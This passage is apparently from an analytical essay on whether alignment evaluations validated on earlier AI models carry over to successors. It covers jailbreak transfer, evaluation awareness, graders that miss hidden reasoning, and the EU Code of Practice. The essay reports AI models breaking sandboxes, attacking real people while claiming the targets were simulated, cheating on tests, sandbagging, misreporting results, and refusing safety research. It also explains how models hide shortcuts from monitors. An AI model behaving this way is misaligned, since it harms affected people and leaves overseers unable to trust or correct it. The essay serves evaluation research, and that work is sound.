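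A change in training can improve a model's score more than it improves the model's behaviour. For example, if a developer trains a model to refuse a list of harmful requests, and the test contains similar requests, the score will improve more than the model's responses to other kinds of requests. The developer should therefore compare what it rewarded and penalised when training each model, and how closely those rewards and penalties resemble the test's scoring rules.

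Lineage matters because models trained from the same base model probably share unmeasured tendencies, which a successor built on a new base may lack. A release's name doesn't reliably show whether the base has changed, since a company may give a new version number to a slightly retrained model or to an entirely new one.

More tools and autonomy give a model more opportunities to misbehave. If a model takes a harmful step once in every 1,000 actions, independently each time, a test with 10 actions has a 1% chance of containing at least one harmful step, and a job with 500 actions has a 39% chance. Moving from short tests to long jobs would therefore change the relation between score and outcome even if the model stayed the same. A developer could correct for this if harmful steps were independent, but a model that cheats once may well be more likely to cheat again to cover it up.

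A grader that relies on a model's written reasoning can detect less when that reasoning is less legible. Suppose a developer penalises a model for every shortcut it mentions in its reasoning. The model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without taking fewer of them. If it used to mention 90 of every 100 shortcuts and now mentions 50, the grader will report a fall of nearly half, although the model takes as many shortcuts as before.

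If a developer knows that the new model went through training of this kind, it has a clear reason not to reuse validity evidence that depends on reading a model's reasoning. Evidence based on records of a model's actions, such as file logs, should be less affected.

### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested whether attacks on one generation of Google's Gemma models work on another. A program began with 400 harmful requests and repeatedly varied them, using tactics such as role play and disguises such as coded text. For each of 288 combinations of tactic, disguise and type of harm, it kept the highest-scoring attack. Mitra ran the program three times against each of four generations, then replayed each collection of attacks on the other three generations.

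An AI judge counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse and its response was harmful. The table shows the results for the two newest generations, in percent.

| Test | Gemma 3, harmful responses | Gemma 4, harmful responses | Gemma 3, all non-refusals | Gemma 4, all non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks developed against other generations | 4.5–6.7 | 1.4–2.8 | 44–46 | 14–18 |
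| Attacks developed against the model itself | 33.7 | 12.3 | 68.7 | 33.9 |

The first version of the study counted non-refusals as successful attacks, so it reported success rates for the replayed attacks of 44–46% on Gemma 3 and 14–18% on Gemma 4. Mitra corrected this in November 2026 because most of those responses were not harmful. For instance, a model might misread a coded request and give a useless reply.

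The same non-refusal rate can also correspond to different rates of harm. Attacks developed against Gemma 2 avoided a refusal 45.5% of the time and produced harm 19.0% of the time. Attacks developed against other generations and replayed on Gemma 3 avoided a refusal about as often, but produced harm only about 5% of the time. An evaluator who assumed from the Gemma 2 results that a 45% non-refusal rate means roughly 19% harm would have overestimated the harm from the replayed attacks about fourfold.

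Reusing old attacks would have led an evaluator to underestimate how well a determined attacker could do. On Gemma 4, old attacks succeeded between a ninth and a quarter as often as attacks developed for that model. Reusing them would also have hidden a difference between generations. Newly developed attacks succeeded much less often on Gemma 1 (21.3%) than on Gemma 3, but old attacks produced harm slightly more often on Gemma 1 (4.7–7.9%).

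The most successful kind of attack also changed. On each of the first three generations, cybercrime requests succeeded more often than any other type, at rates between 47% and 83%. On Gemma 4 they succeeded only 2% of the time, while misinformation requests succeeded 53% of the time. An evaluator who had concentrated on cybercrime because of the earlier results would have found almost no successful attacks on Gemma 4.

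In Mitra's study, a fixed set of plain requests picked out Gemma 3 as the most vulnerable generation, although it greatly understated what an attacker could achieve. When Mitra sent the 400 original requests to each model, 5.2% succeeded on each of the first two generations, 11.3% on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4. These results suggest that Mitra is wrong to conclude that fixed benchmarks would miss the rise in vulnerability at Gemma 3 entirely. However, the collection of attacks that the program had fitted to other models did fail to carry over.

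These results are tentative. With three runs per model, no difference between two generations could reach conventional statistical significance. A larger AI judge confirmed only 34 of the 46 responses that the first judge had labelled harmful, and overall the two judges agreed only weakly about harm. The study measures how easily people can attack a model and has no data from real use. It is still good evidence that two models in the same family can be too different to share an adversarial test.

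### Relying on a general factor

Comparing models would be much easier if alignment were a single trait, because a developer could measure a few behaviours in the successor and infer the others. Petrova and Burden found a general factor across 24 models, which offers some support for this idea. The factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation, compared with 7.8% for the next component. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, and more than 95% of the correlations were positive.

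But the general factor predicts some behaviours far better than others. Going by squared correlations, it explains 93% of the variation in strategic deception but only 5% in sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Nearly all the models did well on the sandbagging scenarios, and scores that barely vary can't correlate strongly with anything, so harder scenarios might show a closer relation. For now, a good general score is very weak evidence that a new model won't sandbag.

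Self-preservation correlated with the factor at −0.11. Petrova and Burden suggest that this may reflect a real tension, because an effective agent has to persist with its goals and a controllable one has to accept interruption. With only 24 models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, so the two may be unrelated. Either way, a developer would have to test self-preservation separately.

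A model with a high overall score can also be weak in a specific area. The three best models each had their lowest score on robustness, which covers resistance to adversarial inputs such as jailbreaks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best overall, averaged 4.88 out of 5 on safety and 4.03 on robustness.

Whether the factor would hold for a new model depends on what produced the factor. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the structure may be unstable, because they had fewer models than behaviours. They also say it may exist only because developers apply similar training to many behaviours at once. If so, the correlations result from how companies have trained their models so far, and might not hold for a model trained differently. For example, if a developer penalised visible deception much more heavily than other faults, its model might score very well on deception but no better than before on anything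 else.

Before release, the developer can test whether the pattern in the reference models holds for the new model. It would measure half the behaviours in the new model, predict the other half from the pattern, and then run the remaining tests. Large errors would show that the pattern doesn't hold. Small errors would justify using fewer tests on similar models, but would not show that any of the scores predict behaviour in real use.

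### Not knowing which differences matter

Critics of this approach can object that nobody knows in advance which differences between models will matter. A developer can compare capability, training and tools carefully and still miss the change that makes its evaluation fail. Mitra, for example, could not say why Gemma 3 was more vulnerable. Gemma 3 was the first of the four models to process images, but its training data and safety training may also have changed, and a more capable model may give an attacker more to exploit. Mitra did not have the training details needed to separate these explanations.

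Even a developer with all the details would struggle to learn from past releases which differences matter. If it has five reference models and describes each by the five characteristics above, a regression has six unknowns and only five data points, so it could fit the validity coefficients perfectly whatever their true cause. Personnel psychologists had far more data and still could not explain why the General Aptitude Test Battery became less valid.

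Defenders can reply that developers can change one thing at a time instead of relying on comparisons between releases. A developer can run the same model with and without a tool, hide its reasoning from the grader, or train two copies of one model that differ only in a single penalty. Comparing the two copies could show, for instance, whether penalising a model for the shortcuts it mentions merely teaches it to hide them. Employers never had this option because they couldn't train two copies of the same clerk differently.

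Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers who list possible threats to a generalisation seem prudent, while those who state the assumptions that would justify it invite criticism. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A developer that releases a model after testing it has assumed that the tests are valid for that model, whether or not it writes the assumption down. The history of situational specificity also counts against treating every possible difference as a reason to reject old evidence, since most of the variation the doctrine was meant to explain turned out to be sampling error.

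The objection still seems right about what experiments can establish. A single experiment can show that a change in training makes a grader less sensitive, which is reason enough not to reuse the old evidence without correction. To show that the evidence carries over, a developer would have to rule out every important difference, including ones that appear only when several changes occur together or when a model becomes much more capable. Experiments on older or smaller models can't rule out all of these. The evidence that reassured psychologists came from hundreds of studies, and no developer has anything comparable.

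It makes sense for a developer to reuse evidence from an old model only if it lists the assumptions this requires, gives a reason for each, and says what observation would refute it. For example, it might assume that its grader catches the same share of each model's false claims about tool results, because the models' reasoning is equally detailed and their training penalised the same things. Before release, it could check this on a few hundred tool calls whose true results are in the logs. If the grader caught 80% of the old model's false claims but only 50% of the new model's, the developer would have to give up the assumption, even if it never found out what had changed.

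## When the model recognises the test or has been trained on it

An evaluation that predicted the behaviour of earlier models can fail to predict a successor's. The successor may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Or its developer may have trained it on the test, or on something very similar, so that its score improves more than its behaviour. Psychologists have argued about the first problem for decades, because many employers test job applicants for honesty.

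### Tests that applicants can see through

Employers use integrity tests to screen out people who are likely to steal, skip work or break rules. Many of the questions are blunt, such as whether the applicant has ever taken anything from an employer. Applicants can usually tell which answer the employer wants.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, pooled 665 validity coefficients and estimated that integrity tests correlate at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Critics objected that much of the evidence came from the companies that publish the tests. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, therefore pooled only studies that met professional standards for validating tests. They found 104, with roughly equal shares from publishers and other researchers. The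 validities in the table are corrected for unreliable criteria. "Misconduct" means what psychologists call counterproductive work behaviour, such as theft and absenteeism.

| Criterion | Studies included | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | All | 0.15 |
| Job performance | By test publishers | 0.27 |
| Job performance | By other researchers | 0.12 |
| Misconduct | All | 0.32 |
| Misconduct | Using employees' own reports | 0.42 |
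| Misconduct | Using other people's reports | 0.11 |
| Misconduct | Using employers' records | 0.15 |

The tests look most valid when they are checked against employees' own reports of misconduct. But somebody who hides a theft from the test may well hide it from the researchers' survey too, and the two answers will then agree although both are false. Defenders can reply that 0.15 is too low, because employers never discover most theft and so their records omit much of what the test should predict. Both points seem right, which would put the true figure between 0.15 and 0.42. A developer that checked an evaluation against a model's own account of its conduct would get a misleadingly high coefficient for the same reason.

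Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) replied for the test industry in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*. They objected that the analysis left out laboratory studies, studies that followed whole workplaces over time, and comparisons of contrasted groups, the known-groups design that researchers now use with model organisms. They also rejected the implication that publishers produce biased research, and thought the analysis gave an incomplete account of how well the tests resist faking. The gap between 0.27 and 0.12 doesn't prove bias, since publishers may have run different kinds of studies, but an employer would be unwise to expect 0.27. Similar caution applies to alignment evaluations, because AI companies have produced much of the evidence on the ones they use.

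Practically every applicant recognises an integrity test, yet even the lowest figures in the table are above zero, so recognition doesn't make a test worthless. A validity coefficient from real applicants already reflects any faking, but one from current employees, who have less reason to fake, may be too high for applicants. Similarly, validation on models that didn't change their behaviour in tests may overstate how well an evaluation works on a model that does.

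### How easily models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, in three ways. First, they gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 transcripts of GPT-5.2's work from several tests and from real and simulated ChatGPT conversations, and asked whether each came from a test. Second, they counted how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. Third, they counted how often its written reasoning dealt with grading or oversight in general, which they call metagaming.

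| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |

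The first column of percentages shows how well the model can recognise a test when asked, and the task was fairly easy. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The second column is closer to what worries evaluators, but it misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. The two columns can differ widely. On the capability tests, the copy recognised nearly every transcript as a test, while the original model never mentioned an alignment test.

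Deployment simulation does well here because its prompts come from real users, but a test for severe misbehaviour has to include temptations that real users rarely provide.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this difficulty when it tried to make its tests more realistic. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated coding environment inside an AI company. Staff used it to run tasks summarised from their real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Models couldn't reliably tell the results from records of the original work, but when asked, they could still reliably distinguish alignment tests from ordinary work. They apparently recognised the task, which gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. A more realistic environment can't remove that clue, because the test has to include the opportunity.

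AISI found no sabotage by any of the three Claude models it tested. Two of them often refused to do some of the safety research, which left fewer runs in which sabotage could have occurred.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the 96% isn't comparable with the 26.8% for another company's model in different tests. Still, an evaluator can no longer assume that such a model treats the scenario as real.

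### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognition biases a score only if the model behaves differently because of it. The misbehaviour rate in a test is

(1 − *s*) × *m*₀ + *s* × *m*₁

where *s* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *m*₀ is its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing, and *m*₁ is its rate when it does. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are equal, *s* doesn't matter. Suppose instead that *m*₀ is 10% and *m*₁ is 1%. A model that suspects a test in 20% of runs scores 8.2%, and a successor that suspects one in 95% of runs scores about 1.5%. The successor looks more than five times better, yet in real use, where suspicion is rare, both models misbehave about 10% of the time.

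Most published figures on awareness are estimates of *s*. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to check whether, in audit transcripts, the model both treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives hardly any idea of whether the influence made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% can't correct the audit's results, even roughly.

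To estimate the difference between *m*₀ and *m*₁, researchers have to change what the model believes and keep everything else the same. In peralice's experiment, adding one line about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating by 27 percentage points and Fable 5.1's by only 4. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the result is also relevant to the figures for Mythos. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some runs even without the added line. If so, 34% is too low an estimate of *m*₀, and the true effect could be larger.

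Other observations by peralice support this. In environments designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, while the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and exaggerate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. If this holds in larger samples, much of the model's improvement is limited to situations that look like traps.

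A model doesn't always behave better as it becomes more aware of being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked the company's o3 model through part of its capabilities training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks concerned alignment. The rate of misbehaviour fluctuated, with no significant net change.

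Later training, up to the model's release, had opposite effects on two of the tests. In the test that puts the model under pressure to falsify a log, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test where the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will stop its developer from deploying it, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the drop in misbehaviour on the first test meant that the model had become honest for good reasons or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

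A model may also behave worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 cybersecurity exercises with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the worst case by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

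An honest mistake of this kind would be a reason to discount what the model did in the test. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their advice seems right, since the original incident involved real people. These results also mean that an evaluator can't apply a standard correction for awareness, because *m*₁ may be higher or lower than *m*₀.

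### The fall from 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic tests whether its models respect the limits of a sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what they can reach. The company weakens the sandbox and records how often a model uses credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used them in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. News coverage such as *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) presented the drop as an improvement in the model. That is the most natural reading, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

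A rough calculation shows how much of the fall suspicion could explain. Suppose Mythos 5.2 would still reach outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test. It would then need to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to score 3.1%. If suspicion affected its behaviour in only 43% of scenarios, the share Anthropic found in its audits, the score would be about 22%, and most of the fall would need another explanation. If suspicion affected its behaviour in 96%, the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility in AISI's test, the score would be 1.6%, and suspicion could account for the whole fall. Neither the 43% nor the 96% comes from the sandbox test, so the calculation can't establish how much of the fall suspicion caused.

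The Opus 5.5 results provide a little evidence that training made a difference. Opus 5.5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, although awareness of being tested shaped its choices less often in the audits (36% compared with 43%). But that gap is small, and the two models could have reached similar scores for different reasons.

Anthropic and AISI have disagreed in much the same way about the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found far less of the behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI said it could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation.

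Anthropic also had an obvious reason to train later models not to do what Mythos 5 had done. If the training scenarios resembled the sandbox test, a later model's score could have improved more than its respect for limits in general, even if it never suspected it was being tested.

Anthropic could narrow down the explanations by running the same scenarios with and without a statement that they are a test. If the rate stayed near 3% in both versions, suspicion would be less likely to explain it, though a model already suspicious in nearly every run would give the same result. Records of real work would be better evidence. Agents sometimes come across credentials they have no permission to use, and the developer can count how often they use them anyway.

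### Whether awareness grows steadily

If awareness of being tested distorted scores by an amount that grew steadily with each release, a developer could correct for it. For example, if tests had understated the real rate of misbehaviour by factors of 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0 in four successive models, the developer could reasonably expect a factor of about 2.4 for the fifth and multiply its test result by that. If the factor jumped suddenly instead, the correction would be useless for the model where it mattered most.

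Anthropic's internal measure looks fairly steady across four recent models, at 32%, 35%, 36% and 43%. Most of the other evidence is less reassuring. The effect of telling the model it was in a benchmark jumped between Fable 5.1 and its immediate successor. In o3, mentions of alignment testing grew tenfold during part of a single training run.

Capability is also not the only cause of evaluation awareness. OpenAI ran a second version of its test of deliberate underperformance, in which a low score, rather than a high one, would block deployment. Evaluation awareness rose significantly over the training run only in the original version, where the model had something to gain by underperforming. A developer that plotted awareness against a general index of capability would miss this difference.

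The measurements may not be comparable over time. Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes this mainly to the newer model refusing more requests and phrasing its refusals differently. Counts of such comments can also be too low if models need to write less in order to think. 凤凰网 reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, say that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

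GPT-5.2 already scored 99% or more on every kind of test when asked whether it was being tested, so this ability can hardly improve further. Models can still change in how often they use it without being asked, and in how they behave when they do. Only the experiments that vary a model's beliefs measure that behaviour directly, and there are too few of them to show a trend. For now, developers have no sound basis for extrapolating the effect from reference models to a successor. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

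### Training on the test

A score can also rise more than behaviour improves when the training resembles the test. AI developers seldom train on the exact items of an alignment evaluation on purpose, but they often train on similar material. OpenAI notes that when developers catch a model misbehaving in real use, they turn the case into an evaluation and then work to improve the score. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but it means that an evaluation may have been new to the reference models and familiar to the successor, in which case the old validity coefficient is not a reliable guide to how valid the test is for the successor.

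A developer can fit a model to a test without training on it, by choosing among versions. Suppose a developer makes 150 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in exactly 10% of situations, and runs each version once through the same 100 scenarios. By luck alone, the best version will typically misbehave in only about 3 of them, but it will still misbehave 10% of the time if released. Few developers would choose this crudely, but any choice based on a noisy score has some of the same effect.

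Developers usually check for this with a held-out test, which they don't use in training or in choosing between versions and run after the model is finished. If scores on the familiar tests have improved much more than the score on the held-out one, the training has mostly fitted the model to the familiar tests.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used this check on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and flattery. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small model to behave better. Each attempt was scored on three to five public benchmarks for that fault. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but could not see the questions, and nobody told them that a further benchmark existed.

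For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. If a model starts at 60 out of 100 and reaches 80, the share is one half. They combined the shares by multiplying them and taking a root (the geometric mean), so a method that did very well on two benchmarks but made no improvement on a third scored zero overall. This made it harder to succeed by fitting one test.

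On all ten faults, the method with the best total score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not generalise. The second result is more useful for judging a successor, because it suggests that a better score on a single familiar evaluation is weak evidence of better behaviour, and that improvement on several tests that measure the same fault in different ways is considerably stronger evidence.

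Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further. They recognised that it was then no longer held out, so they relied on Petri's simulated conversations for an independent test. The chosen methods reduced almost all of the ten faults in those conversations too, and also worked when they applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

They also checked whether the agents cheated, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, which is a smaller case of the same problem as the 150 versions. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark's format. One of the resubmissions reached the top three for its fault, but none of the attempts that imitated a benchmark did.

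In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on alignment, close to the released model's 72%. This evidence is weaker because the score came from Petri audits, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that score. However, the researchers rejected any training data that made the model more aware of being evaluated, which guards against one way of raising the score without improving behaviour.

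Chen and colleagues describe all these tests as proxies for misbehaviour in real use, which they did not measure. That matters because a held-out test can't detect misbehaviour in a model that behaves well in every test it recognises. The table shows what a developer would see under the pure form of each of three explanations for a better score.

| Explanation | Familiar test | Held-out test | Real use |
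|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves better in general | Better | Better | Better |
| Training fitted the familiar test | Better | No change | No change |
| The model behaves better whenever it recognises a test | Better | Better | No change |

Before release, a developer can fill in only the first two columns of results. These show whether a model has been fitted to one test, but not whether it behaves better everywhere or only in tests. To find that out, the developer has to vary what the model believes about its situation or observe it in real use.

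A held-out test can also influence the next version of a model without any of its questions entering the training data, if the developer dislikes the result and retrains the model. Evidence from reference models should therefore include a record of when the developer first used each test to make a decision. Without that record, an outside evaluator can't tell whether a test that was held out for one model is still held out for its successor.

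## Deciding how much new validation a successor needs

A developer with a finished successor model can rely on the validity evidence from earlier models, run a small local validation study on the successor, or treat the evaluation as unvalidated for it. The developer has to make this choice separately for each claim, because the same evidence may be good enough for one claim and useless for another.

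### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the claim, the decision that depends on it and what a wrong decision would cost.
2. Look for known differences that would break the link between score and behaviour, such as training on material that resembles the test. If there is one and nobody can correct for it, the old evidence no longer applies, so go to step 4.
3. Estimate the evaluation's validity for the successor under several plausible values of the residual standard deviation, the real spread in validity between models. If the decision would be the same under all of them, rely on the old evidence.
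4. Otherwise, ask whether an affordable study could produce a result that would change the decision. If so, run it. If not, treat the evaluation as unvalidated.

The table applies the procedure to four invented cases.

| Claim | How the successor differs | Cost of a mistake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| These five behaviours will be the most common, so staff should monitor them first | Slightly retrained, same kind of work | Some wasted monitoring | Rely on the old evidence |
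| It will lie about its tools less often than its predecessor | Same base model, new safety training | A fault the developer can fix after release | Small local study |
| It will cheat on fewer than 1% of coding tasks | New base model, much longer tasks | Customers lose work | Local study on long tasks |
| It will never sabotage safety research | New base model, new abilities | Severe and perhaps irreversible | Treat as unvalidated |

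In the last case, a local study would be worthwhile for some purposes, but no feasible study could show that sabotage never happens. The developer should also compare the successor with the models on which it validated the evaluation, not just with the last release, because small differences between releases could add up to a large one unnoticed.

A local study before release can't use deployment data, so it needs a substitute criterion, such as planted faults or logs of what the model's tools returned. The study also takes time that developers may not have planned for.

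Whether a study is worth its cost depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the evaluation no longer works, and a $20,000 study would detect this half the time. If we ignore false alarms, the study would prevent a mistake in 2.5% of releases, so it is worth running if a mistake would cost more than $800,000.

A developer can still learn from an evaluation it treats as unvalidated. If a model deletes another team's file during a test, the developer knows the model can do this, even if the test predicts other behavior poorly. But the developer can't count a good score as evidence of safety, and has to justify the release another way, such as by limiting what the model can access.

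Anthropic (2026) did something similar with a capability test. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

### Combining a small study with the old evidence

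Suppose the five reference models from the pooling example have a mean validity of 0.47. The developer runs a local study of 40 behaviours on the successor and finds a validity of 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.15. The developer could conclude either that the evaluation works much less well on the successor or that the low result was due to chance.

A Bayesian update combines the two results, using the same formula as partial pooling:

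updated estimate = *w* × local result + (1 − *w*) × pooled mean

where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + squared standard error of the local result), and *τ* is the residual standard deviation. If *τ* is 0.15, *τ*² and the squared standard error are both 0.0225. The two results therefore get equal weight, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.47, or about 0.34. If *τ* is 0.05, the local result gets only a tenth of the weight, and the estimate is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.47, or about 0.44.

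| | *τ* = 0.15 | *τ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true validity between models | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| Sampling variance of the local result | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Weight on the local result | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Updated estimate | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation of the updated estimate | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the true validity is below 0.30 | 37% | 0.1% |

If the developer had decided beforehand to stop using the evaluation when its validity was probably below 0.30, it would keep the evaluation in both cases. But if it could tolerate only a 10% chance of validity below 0.30, the decision would depend on *τ*. A developer that accepted the original procedure's estimate of zero for *τ* would give the local result no weight.

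The calculation also treats the pooled mean of 0.47 as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty in a mean based on five models lowers the two estimates to about 0.32 and 0.41.

Five reference models are too few to settle which value of *τ* is right, and the local study barely helps. A result as low as 0.20 is only about 1.4 times as likely if *τ* is 0.15 as it is if *τ* is 0.05, because sampling error in a study of 40 behaviours can easily produce a result that low even when validity hardly varies between models.

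A larger study would be much more informative. If the developer measured 200 distinct behaviours and still found 0.20, that result would be about 22 times as likely under the larger value of *τ* as under the smaller one. The updated estimate under the larger value would be about 0.25. The extra behaviours would make the local result more precise and provide evidence that validity varies between models.

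Personnel psychologists have studied the same choice. Newman, Jacobs and Bartram (2007), in *Choosing the Best Method for Local Validity Estimation*, compared the accuracy of a local study, a pooled estimate and a Bayesian combination of the two. Their recommendations depend on how much true validity varies and how many studies are in the pool. Brannick (2001), in *Implications of Empirical Bayes Meta-analysis for Test Validation*, used published analyses to show that local validation becomes more important as that variation grows. Employers can follow this advice more easily than AI developers can, because employers often have dozens of studies from which to estimate the variation.

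With so few reference models, the developer should calculate the estimate under several values of *τ* and choose which one to act on by how much harm a mistake would do. The difference between a validity of 0.34 and 0.44 hardly matters for deciding which behaviours to monitor first. Before removing a safeguard because of a good score, the developer should assume the larger value of *τ* unless it has good evidence for the smaller one.

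### What a clean result leaves open

Correlations are little help when the claim is that a behaviour is absent. The developer will instead have run the successor through a number of trials and seen no misbehaviour. The highest rate of misbehaviour that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the behaviour never appears in 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. A study that finds no cases in 40 trials is compatible with rates up to about 7%, so it provides almost no evidence about rare, severe behaviour.

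If a developer finds no cases in a million conversations and the model then has 100 million, the result is still compatible with as many as 300 cases. The true number could be higher if the grader misses cases. With a sensitivity of 40%, the upper limit on the rate after *n* clean trials rises from 3/*n* to 7.5/*n*. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the trials, so a million clean conversations about recipes and homework would not show what the model does when it finds a colleague's password.

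Combining the successor's trials with those from earlier models assumes that the successor misbehaves at the same rate as they did, which is what the developer is trying to find out. If five reference models each had 20,000 clean trials and the successor has had 1,000, the combined trials give an upper limit on the misbehaviour rate of about 3 in 100,000, while the successor's own trials give 3 in 1,000. The developer could check the assumption of equal rates for common faults by comparing the models, but not for a behaviour that no model has ever shown, because there are no rates to compare.

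### What current rules require

The European Union has the most explicit rules on reusing evidence about an earlier model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter matters only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

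Under the Code, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, the developer can skip evaluation by independent outsiders for that risk and need not give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the updated reports otherwise required at least every six months for its most capable models.

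The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

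The developer must know the reference model well and allow a wide enough margin for measurement error and missing information. A reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, but models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 are exempt if there is no other reason to think their risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

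The benchmark condition suits tests of dangerous abilities, where a lower score means less danger. It is less useful for alignment, because a model can be less capable than its predecessor and still be more inclined to cheat. The third condition covers propensities, but only differences the developer knows about. A change that stops an alignment evaluation from working could well go unnoticed.

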